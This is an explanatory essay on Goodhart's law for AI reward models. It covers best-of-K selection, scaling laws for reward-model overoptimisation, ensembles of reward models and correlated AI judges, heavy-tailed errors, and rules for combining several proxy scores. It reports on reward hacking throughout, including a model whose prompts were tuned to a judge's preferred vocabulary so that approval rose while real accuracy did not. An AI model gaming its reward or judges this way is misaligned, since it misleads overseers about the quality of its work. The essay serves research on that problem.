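# Choosing outcomes that hold up across several proxies of value, and testing them on held-out criteria

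## Why the outcome that scores highest on one proxy is often not the best

A proxy is a measurable score used in place of what someone actually cares about, the true value. Exam marks stand in for learning, and citation counts for the worth of a piece of research. In artificial intelligence, a common proxy is the output of a reward model, a model trained on examples to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. People use proxies because the true value is slow or expensive to measure, and often impossible. With most proxies that stay in use, the higher-scoring option is usually better in ordinary cases.

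Searching for the highest score on a proxy favours errors that raise the score as readily as it favours real quality. This problem is popularly known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

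The amount of damage depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the search pushes towards a high score. There are two main ways to apply this pressure with an AI model. The simpler is best-of-K selection, which draws K outputs from the unchanged model, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. The other is to train the model, usually by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. Selection can only return an output that the original model would have produced given enough tries, whereas training can make an extremely rare output the usual one.

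### A worked example

Gans (2026) gives a small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. A language model can answer a prompt in one of three ways. Each answer has a true quality and a spurious score, which measures a feature that people favoured in the preference data but that has no real bearing on quality. The proxy gives quality a weight of 0.6 and the spurious score a weight of 0.4.

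| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Spurious score | Proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C is the worst answer but has the highest proxy score. The proxy still looks fine on the model's normal output because it correctly ranks A above B, and those two make up 98% of what the model produces. Across the model's ordinary answers, the correlation between proxy and quality is about 0.88. Someone who checked the proxy on a couple of dozen typical answers would probably have approved it.

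Best-of-K selection on this proxy picks C whenever C is among the K draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^K. Otherwise it picks A if A is among the draws, and B only if every draw is B. This gives the following averages.

| K | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.734 |
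| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

A little selection helps considerably, because it mostly replaces B with A. After four draws, B is rarely still the choice, and further draws mainly raise the chance of finding C. The proxy score then keeps rising slowly while the true value falls sharply, which is called overoptimisation. By K = 20, the chooser would have done better to take the first answer.

Gans works through the training version, in which reinforcement learning includes a penalty, weighted by a number λ, for departing from the model's original behaviour. Under the trained model, each answer's probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(proxy score/λ). As λ shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to C. Expected quality rises from 0.743 to about 0.86 at λ = 0.05, then falls to about 0.55 at λ = 0.005 and approaches 0.4.

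### The optimiser's curse

C wins because the proxy has a specific flaw. But even a proxy with only random errors misleads anyone who takes the winner's score at face value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) makes this point about decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options are all truly worth zero. The analyst's estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

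On average, the estimate for the winner, the option with the highest estimate, is at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher whenever noise can change which option wins. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, J. J's estimate is unbiased, so on average it equals J's true value, which is at least as high as the winner's true value.

The overestimate shrinks slowly as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in the original paper and published new figures. With true values one unit apart, the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average (the uncorrected figure was 0.22). At two units apart, the choice is right 92% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.21. The overestimate grows as more candidates are considered.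 When all the options are equally good, the highest of K noisy estimates grows roughly as the square root of 2 log K.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism": shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If true values and errors are both normal and independent of each other, the right amount of shrinkage has a simple form. The expected true value is the prior average plus the score's excess over that average, multiplied by

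Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

When the noise and the true values have equal variance, on average half of any apparent advantage is noise. If every option's estimate is equally noisy, correcting for this shrinks all the advantages by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. The top-scoring option is still the best bet, but it is not as good as it looks. If some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking can change, because an option with a noisier estimate loses more of its lead.

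### Four forms of Goodhart's law

This kind of shrinkage would not have helped with answer C, because its problem is not random noise. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimisation can break the statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise in a proxy. A proxy equals the goal plus some difference, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high difference. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that drafts on height alone gets players who are better than average but misses many of the best. The optimiser's curse is an instance of this effect. Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

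*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the relationship between the proxy and value was observed. For example, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned at low altitude fails higher up. The relationship itself may change, as it does with wind, or it may have been an approximation that was good enough over the range where it was fitted. Answer C fits this description because it is rare in the data that made the proxy look good and scores at the very top of the proxy's range.

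In *causal* Goodhart, the person using the proxy changes it directly, which breaks the proxy's correlation with the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the metric without anyone learning more. In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody else with different aims responds to the proxy. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

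Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law. The causal form requires an intervention, and the adversarial form requires another agent. In practice these forms overlap, and an adversary may well steer the chooser into an extremal case.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original post, argues that the regressional form is not Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, because with normal noise a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true value, however extreme the score. But that depends on the noise being well behaved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the model in which the proxy is the goal plus an error, and finds that the tails of the two distributions matter a great deal. With normal errors the effect is very weak. If the errors follow a power law with a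 thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes. The proxy and the goal are then negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases, because higher scores there tend to come from larger errors. So noise with no pattern to it can also make hard optimisation harmful, and a chooser who has seen only moderate scores may have little idea which kind of noise is present.

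### Measuring the rise and fall

For a long time the evidence for overoptimisation in language models was mostly anecdotal. People noticed that models trained hard against a reward model began to produce strange or bloated answers, but plotting true value against optimisation pressure would have required a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold judge", and treated its scores as the true value. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a GPT-3-era language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold judge.

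They also measured optimisation pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model has moved from the starting one. Each output has a probability under the optimised model and a probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the optimised model's outputs. It is zero if the models behave identically. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

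Best-of-K selection moves the distribution of outcomes by log K − (K − 1)/K nats. This is close to log K because picking the best of K is roughly like sampling from the top 1/K of the distribution. The shift is about 0.6 nats for best of 4, 5.9 for best of 1,000, and 10 for best of 60,000, so moving far by selection takes a very large number of samples. In an undated post on the mathematics, OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation its reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective started to fall.

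Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from the starting model's average, first rises and then falls. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted were

- best-of-K selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The selection curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and declines more gradually. The selection formula was chosen using data only up to K = 1,000, and it still held when the experiment was later run up to K = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing points would have been.

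Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. A bigger language model gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount. An explicit penalty on KL divergence, often recommended as a safeguard, acted like early stopping and gave no higher gold score at a given distance from the starting model. The paper warns that this may depend on its settings. KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods, since reinforcement learning needed far more of it than selection did to get the same change in score.

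"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" relates its curves to the four forms of Goodhart's law. Well-behaved regressional noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never make it fall. The paper attributes the fall, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, a proxy that learned to prefer longer answers will keep preferring them after extra length stops helping. The researchers did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

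The gold judge is the obvious weak point because it is itself a reward model, and the curves don't show how far its scores are from what people really want. It also came from the same GPT-3 family as its proxies, and reward models tend to resemble one another, so the proxies may have predicted its scores better than they would have predicted people's judgments. The general shape of the curves does seem to extend beyond this set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the stand-in for true value, and the curve described those results well.

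### What work from 2026 adds

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but could not find a clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a universe of possible answers whose true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A policy may look at M pairwise comparisons and may move at most D nats from a starting model that knows nothing about the rewards. They prove that its expected gain is at most

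σ √(2 · min{D, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of answers relevant to any given prompt. The bound has two halves. Moving D nats from a model that is blind to the rewards can gain at most σ√(2D), however good the information. And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of 2pM normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log 2pM) above the average. This is the arithmetic of the optimiser's curse again, only now the maximum is over true rewards instead of errors.

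On this account, extra data helps very little. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%. The bound also suggests optimising until D is around log(pM), beyond which the comparisons contain no more information to exploit.

The experiments use a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) accounts for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line. These fits show that growth is slow but don't establish its exact form, because plain log M accounts for 99.0% and fits that proxy slightly better when the labels are noisy. Aouad and colleagues also approximated the result of reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed pool of answers, instead of training a policy with it.

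The theory also explains the rise and the ceiling better than the fall. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, and with such a proxy, allowing optimisation to move further can never reduce the expected reward. A downturn like the one in Gao's curves has to come from a proxy that is systematically wrong about the answers that optimisation reaches.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that true value need not rise and then fall as K grows, even when the proxy is imperfect. A proxy that overstates every answer by the same constant still ranks the answers perfectly, so selection does no harm at any K. Under other conditions, true value can decline from the outset, or decline and then recover. The shape of the curve depends on where the proxy's errors lie relative to the outputs that the search favours.

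Wahi also treats revising prompts as a third way to apply pressure, alongside selection and training. In one production system, instructing the model to use an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's approval rate for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change, so there was no decline to signal a problem.

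One defence is to choose with several different proxies, so that an outcome has to do reasonably well on all of them and cannot win just because one overrates it. The other is to keep some criterion out of the optimisation and use it afterwards to check whether the winner is any good. Either could have caught answer C, but a second proxy would have helped only if it did not also reward the spurious feature, and a held-out check only if nobody had already used it to pick the answer.

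## When adding more proxies helps: independent and shared errors

In the three-answer example, C won because its spurious score outweighed its poor quality. Suppose the chooser adds a second proxy that also gives quality a weight of 0.6, but gives the other 0.4 to a different spurious feature, on which A scores 0.3, B 0.2 and C 0.1.

| Answer | True quality | First proxy | Second proxy | Mean | Minimum |
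| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The chooser now picks A whether it takes the highest mean or the highest minimum. Searching hard is no longer dangerous either. When the first proxy alone chose the best of 100 draws, the average quality was 0.466. Choosing by the mean picks A almost every time, and the average quality is 0.90.

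If the second proxy has the same spurious scores as the first, its scores become 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The mean and the minimum are then those same three numbers, so C wins again, however many copies of the first proxy we add.

Correcting the choice with a second proxy may be harder in practice than this example suggests. C led A by only 0.02, so a slight difference between the proxies is enough to reverse their order. If the second proxy matched the first on A and B, A would have the highest mean whenever C's second spurious score was below 0.9. If C's lead were larger, the second proxy would have to score C much lower than the first did.

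### How much error averaging removes

Suppose we put J proxies on one scale and subtract any constant that a proxy adds to every answer. A proxy's error on an answer is then its score minus the answer's true value. Suppose also that each error has mean zero and variance σ², and that the correlation between two proxies' errors averages ρ over all pairs.

The variance of the mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) ordered pairs whose covariances average ρσ². So

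Var(mean error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The same quantity can be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J. The first term comes from errors the proxies share, which averaging does not reduce. The second comes from their independent errors and shrinks as J grows.

The effective number of proxies is the number of independent ones whose mean would have the same variance. Setting σ²/J_eff equal to the expression above gives

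J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians have long used this formula to calculate the effective size of a sample when neighbours give similar answers. With positive ρ, the effective number of proxies approaches 1/ρ as J grows and never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.5, where the limit is 2, five proxies are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. Two proxies with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 1.82 independent ones, so they provide more information than five with a correlation of 0.5.

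The effective number compares the mean of the proxies with a typical proxy. If the proxies differ in accuracy, it can be well above one even when the best single proxy is more accurate than the mean.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a more optimistic result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*: under assumptions they describe as mild, averaging n reward models brings the trained model's true reward towards the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. The variance formula gives the same rate when ρ is zero. With any fixed positive correlation, the variance of the mean error levels off at ρσ², so how mild the assumptions are depends on whether real reward models share errors.

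### What best-of-K selection does with the remaining error

The variance describes the error on a typical answer, but a search for high scores tends to return answers with untypically large errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the resulting overstatement, which is the winner's mean proxy score minus its true value. For best-of-K selection the expected overstatement, leaving aside any constant that the proxies add to every answer, is at most

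√(2v ln K).

The bound assumes that the mean error on a candidate, z, is sub-Gaussian. Roughly, this means that big errors are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v. Precisely, for every number λ, the average of exp(λz) must be no larger than exp(λ²v/2), its value for that normal distribution. If the errors are normal, v is the variance from the formula above. For other sub-Gaussian errors, v may have to be larger than the variance.

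The proof starts from the fact that the winner's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors. The exponential of λ times that largest error is one of K positive terms, so it is at most their sum, which averages at most K·exp(λ²v/2). By Jensen's inequality, the largest error then averages at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2. Choosing λ = √(2 ln K/v) minimizes this and gives the bound. The candidates' errors don't need to be independent of one another.

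With K = 32 and σ = 1, and normal errors, the bound takes these values:

| Proxies | v | Bound on expected overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1 | 2.63 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.04 |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 |
| Five independent | 0.2 | 1.18 |

Adding effective proxies also lets the chooser search more candidates for the same bound. Since v equals σ²/J_eff, the bound depends only on ln K divided by J_eff, so J_eff effective proxies with K^J_eff candidates have the same bound as one proxy with K. If one proxy allows 32 candidates at a given bound, five independent proxies allow about 34 million. With a correlation of 0.5 between the five proxies, the number falls to about 320.

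Afrin and Shihab also bound lost quality, which matters more than overstatement. On average, the winner falls short of the best candidate in the draw by at most 2√(2v ln K). Both bounds are loose. In simulations with normal errors across 120 combinations of J, K and ρ, average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and average lost quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

The bound is hard to turn into a guarantee for real proxies because nobody knows v. Afrin and Shihab also derive a version that estimates the variance from data. It assumes that scores lie in a fixed range, and it needs two separate measures of true quality. The errors in these measures must average zero and be uncorrelated with each other and with the proxies' combined error. Afrin and Shihab tested this version on 80 pairs of answers from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers. The typical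 estimated variance was 0.017 and the allowance for estimation error was about 0.61, so the guarantee was valid but uninformative. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need roughly 100,000 pairs.

### Why the scores can't reveal an error that all the proxies share

This analysis assumes that ρ is known, but calculating ρ requires the errors, which can't be calculated without the true value. A shortcut is to measure how much the proxies' scores differ, but this assumes that proxies that agree are probably right.

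Disagreement here means the average squared distance of the individual scores from their mean. Under the assumptions above, its expected value is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which equals σ² minus the variance of the error in the mean. For a given σ², less disagreement therefore goes with more error in the mean. With five proxies and σ = 1, independent errors give a disagreement of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2 in the mean. At ρ = 0.9, disagreement is only 0.08 and the error variance is 0.92. Low disagreement can also occur because σ² is small and every proxy is accurate, so the chooser still needs to know whether the errors are small or shared.

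Afrin and Shihab prove in Proposition 4 that no analysis of the scores alone can determine the error that the proxies share. Write proxy j's score on answer a as q(a) + e_j(a), the true quality plus an error. Take any function h(a) that averages zero over the candidates, and imagine a second world in which the true quality is q(a) + h(a) and each proxy's error is e_j(a) − h(a). The h(a) terms cancel, so every score is the same in both worlds, and so are the correlations, the disagreement between proxies and the output of any statistical model fitted to the scores. But the shared error differs by h, and the best answer may differ too.

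The two identical proxies in the opening example illustrate this. Both give scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If those are the true qualities, up to a constant, the proxies are perfect and C is the best answer. But the true qualities could also be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, which would make C the worst. Someone who has only the scores can't tell which is true.

The proposition leaves the chooser two options. They can assume something about the errors, for example that a particular proxy shares none with the others, or they can use an outside standard, such as a human verdict or a program that checks the answer.

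An outside standard has errors of its own. Measuring every proxy against the same noisy standard adds the same noise to every measured error, so the proxies seem to share more error than they do. If the proxies' errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.25, and the standard has independent noise with variance 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.75/1.5 = 0.5. The ceiling on the effective number of proxies then appears to be 2 when it is really 4. Two standards would fix this if their errors were independent of each other and of the proxies' errors, because the covariance between errors measured against one and errors measured against the other equals the true covariance of the proxies' errors. Afrin and Shihab's two held-out judges didn't always rank answers alike, so finding such a pair may not be easy.

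### How many independent judges a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared error in a panel of nine language models from seven developers. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority label. Kohli also tested the panel on SNLI, which is the same task with other sentences, and on AlphaNLI, in which the models choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. In the RewardBench test, which has its own correct labels, they choose the better of two answers to a prompt. This is the closest of the tests to what a reward model does.

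| Task | Average error correlation | Effective number, of 9 | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been about 94% accurate. At a correlation of 0.391, any number of similar judges is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones, and an average panel of five was already equivalent to 1.96. If proxies used for best-of-32 selection had this correlation, nine of them would lower the overstatement bound from 2.63 to 1.78, compared with 0.88 for nine independent proxies.

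Picking judges from different developers helped very little. The average correlation between judges from the same developer was only about 0.05 higher than between judges from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each developer, the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94. By a rough estimate, ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

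When all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 MNLI items, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. But independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of the unanimous items, not 9.1%, and human labels were needed to discover the higher error rate.

Some of the correlation may come from using the majority label as the standard. When a pair of sentences is ambiguous, that label is debatable, and good judges can be marked wrong together for disagreeing with it. This can't explain all of the correlation, because the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. The judges also date from 2024 and 2025, and they classified fixed items that nobody had optimised to fool them.

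Afrin and Shihab found that four judges scoring candidate answers had an effective number of about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56. They used another learned judge as the standard, and its noise probably lowered the effective number. Even after a generous correction for this, panels of AI judges seem to be worth far fewer independent opinions than they have members.

### Parts of value that no proxy measures

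The variance formula assumes that errors are random and that the search doesn't affect them. Omitting part of value from the proxies can be worse than random error, because the search may reduce the omitted part to raise the proxy scores.

Say a school has nine hours to divide among reading, maths and music, and the value of each subject is the square root of its hours. An equal split has a total value of 3√3, or 5.20. The available tests cover only reading and maths. If the school maximises the total value of the tested subjects, it gives 4.5 hours to each and none to music. Compared with the equal split, this raises the measured value from 3.46 to 4.24 but lowers the total value from 5.20 to 4.24. Adding ten more reading and maths tests would not change the timetable, even if their marking errors were independent, because they would also omit music.

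With square roots the loss is limited. If the value of music were the logarithm of its hours, the total would fall without limit as those hours approached zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study the general case, where people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the proxy includes only some of them. They give conditions under which continuing to optimise any such incomplete proxy makes total value arbitrarily low. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe this as arbitrarily large losses in the unmeasured features in exchange for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy.

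This happens only when the omitted part competes with the measured ones. Otherwise the search mostly has little effect on it. Past data can hide the competition, since well-run schools may be good at both music and reading, and the tests then look like fair measures of the whole until somebody starts optimising for them. A crude measure of music would help more here than any number of precise reading tests. But somebody has to think of including music, because every test shares this error of omission and so, by Proposition 4, nothing in the test scores can reveal it.

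### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound on overstatement grows very slowly with K because it assumes that large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that true values follow a standard normal distribution but a proxy's error exceeds x with probability about 1/x³. A candidate might score 10 because its true value is near 10 (a probability of around 1 in 10²³) or because its error is near 10 (around 1 in 1,000). Almost every candidate with that score therefore has an ordinary true value and a huge error. A modest search still helps, because modest scores partly reflect true value. But as the search gets longer, the winner's average true value falls back to that of a random draw.

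The tail of the error also determines whether Goodhart's law takes its weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, or its strong form, in which it does harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* makes this distinction, but leaves open what happens when errors depend on the true value, as they presumably often do. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect if the goal and the error are both light-tailed. They also construct a case in which overoptimisation occurs with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error that depends on it. In the worst cases that Maier and colleagues review, expected true value falls without limit.

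Averaging gives little protection against errors like these, even when they are independent. The mean of J such errors exceeds a large number t mainly when a single error exceeds Jt, which has probability of about J/(Jt)³, or 1/(J²t³). A huge mean error is therefore 25 times rarer with five proxies than with one, so a search over 25 times as many candidates will still find one. With normal errors, averaging five proxies raised the number of candidates needed to find an equally large error from 32 to 34 million. Requiring every proxy to give a high score works much better, because a single enormous error is then not enough to get a candidate selected.

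A penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). If answers with an error of x make up a fraction 1/√x of a model's output, its average proxy score rises by about √x. Under the tail above, their original probability was about 1/x³, so the divergence is roughly 2.5 ln x/√x. As x grows, the average score goes to infinity and the divergence goes to zero, while the true value barely changes. The paper also found that the tails of some existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed error, so the problem may apply more to future proxies than to those in use.

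### Which forms of Goodhart's law several proxies can reduce

Using several proxies helps most against the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which comes from noise. Averaging the proxies reduces the variance of their error, but not below the shared part, ρσ², where σ² is the error variance of each proxy and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two.

Adding proxies can reduce the extremal form if the proxies fail in different places, as with answer C, which was at the top of the first proxy's range and the bottom of the second's. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are unlikely to help here, because they lack data in the same region. The correlation between proxies' errors may also be much higher on the unusual answers that a hard search finds than on typical answers.

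A second proxy gives some protection against the causal form as long as no single intervention affects both proxies. For example, a teacher who alters the school's grades doesn't alter the results of an external exam, but this protection is lost if the school also marks the exam.

Extra proxies are least reliable against an adversary who knows all of them, because the adversary will look for outcomes that score well on every proxy without being good. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that adapt as they go. The extension holds only if the errors still average zero and have light tails given everything observed earlier in the search, and a competent adversary will try to break that condition.

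### Wentworth's objection

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts from a popular reading of Goodhart's law, that optimising any imperfectly correlated proxy hard enough will fail to achieve what the optimiser wanted. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth (2022) bases a research programme on a similar idea. He retells the story of a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when it was paid by number, then heavy lumps when the planners switched to total weight. He argues that powerful AI would optimise far harder than a factory manager, and that "crappy proxies won't cut it".

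Wentworth thinks some formulas can hold up. If an engineer ensures only that a device's leaked radio signal has zero correlation with its internal signals, an adversary could still extract secrets from more complicated statistics. Zero mutual information is a stricter condition and leaves nothing to extract, however hard the adversary tries. Wentworth calls a definition this robust the "True Name" of a concept, and he wants alignment researchers to find the True Names of things like goals and human values. He doesn't discuss using several proxies at once, but his argument seems to count against that too, since a collection of imperfect proxies is still imperfect.

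The planners in the story used their proxies one after the other. If they had required a high count and a high total weight together, tiny nails and lumps would both have failed. The factory could still have made nails from metal too soft to hammer, so Wentworth is right that a determined optimiser moves on to whatever nobody measured. But it would have had to find a new way to meet the targets with bad nails, and some optimisers run out of capability or time first. Wentworth points out that competitive markets and reputations eventually produced good nails without anyone defining a good nail mathematically, though he adds that people got markets badly wrong many times along the way, and that with powerful AI a mistake might go unnoticed until it is too late.

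The popular reading is also too strong mathematically, since with independent normal errors a higher score never means a lower expected true value. If a proxy is within ε of the true value for every possible option, the option that maximises it is within 2ε of the best, however hard we optimise. Optimisation can go badly wrong only if the proxy has a large error on some option the search can reach. Using several proxies helps when their large errors fall on different options, which is a much weaker requirement than having a True Name.

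*All I know is Goodhart* uses the same factory to argue that anyone who expects a proxy to fail already knows more than the proxy records, and could use that knowledge. Suppose the proxy is the number of pieces of metal, and somebody values twice that number minus the number of real nails. Maximising the proxy serves this person very well. Nobody has such values, but ruling them out takes some knowledge of what people do value.

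Wentworth's case is strongest for an agent with almost unlimited capability. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion for an agent that fully maximises a fixed objective defined over outcomes. They measure an objective by how many bits of information it carries about the designer's preferences, and argue that a safe one would need impractically many. A combination of proxies is still one fixed objective, so an extra proxy helps only through the new information it adds. Their model also implies that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable outcomes.

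We therefore have to choose how much optimisation pressure to apply, and we can apply more when we use several proxies with different errors. Maier and colleagues object that nobody can say in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm, and they want a firm limit on it for general-purpose AI. Their objection also applies to a panel of proxies because, by Proposition 4, we can't tell from the panel's scores alone when the search has begun to exploit an error that all the proxies share.

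## Rules for combining several scores into one choice

With two proxies, the mean and the minimum both ruled out answer C. The two rules often lead to different choices when an outcome scores very high on some proxies and low on another. The next example has three new outcomes, A, B and D, each scored out of 10 by three proxies.

| Outcome | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 | Proxy 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
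| A | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The next table applies the common combining rules. In it, s is an outcome's score on one proxy, and the variance is the average squared distance of the outcome's three scores from their mean.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | D | Pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | sum of s / number of proxies | 7.33 | 6.67 | 7.00 | A |
| Minimum (maximin) | lowest s | 2 | 6 | 5 | B |
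| Variance penalty, weight 0.1 | mean − 0.1 × variance | 5.91 | 6.64 | 6.80 | D |
| Variance penalty, weight 0.5 | mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.22 | 6.56 | 6.00 | B |
| Geometric mean | cube root of the product | 5.85 | 6.65 | 6.84 | D |
| Soft maximin, β = 0.1 | −(1/β) ln(mean of exp(−βs)) | 6.57 | 6.66 | 6.90 | D |
| Soft maximin, β = 1 | the same | 3.10 | 6.55 | 6.00 | B |
| Floor of 5, then highest mean | mean, if every s is at least 5 | fails | 6.67 | 7.00 | D |
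| Minimax regret (lowest wins) | largest shortfall from the best s on any proxy | 4 | 3 | 2 | D |

Each of the three outcomes wins under some rule, so the choice of rule matters as much as the scores. None of the rules can correct an error that all the proxies share.

### The mean and the minimum

The mean is the natural choice if the proxies are three estimates of the same thing. When their errors are independent and normal with the same variance σ², the mean uses all the information in the scores, while the minimum loses some of it. The error variance is 0.33σ² for the mean of the three proxies and 0.56σ² for the minimum, so the minimum is about as precise as the mean of 1.8 proxies.

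The mean fails when a high score on one proxy shouldn't make up for a low score on another. Even if A's third score fell to 1.1, its mean would still be higher than D's. If the third proxy measures whether a bridge can carry its load, a low score should rule the bridge out, however well it scores on cost and appearance. Even when all the proxies measure the same thing, the mean gives little protection against one very large error in a single score.

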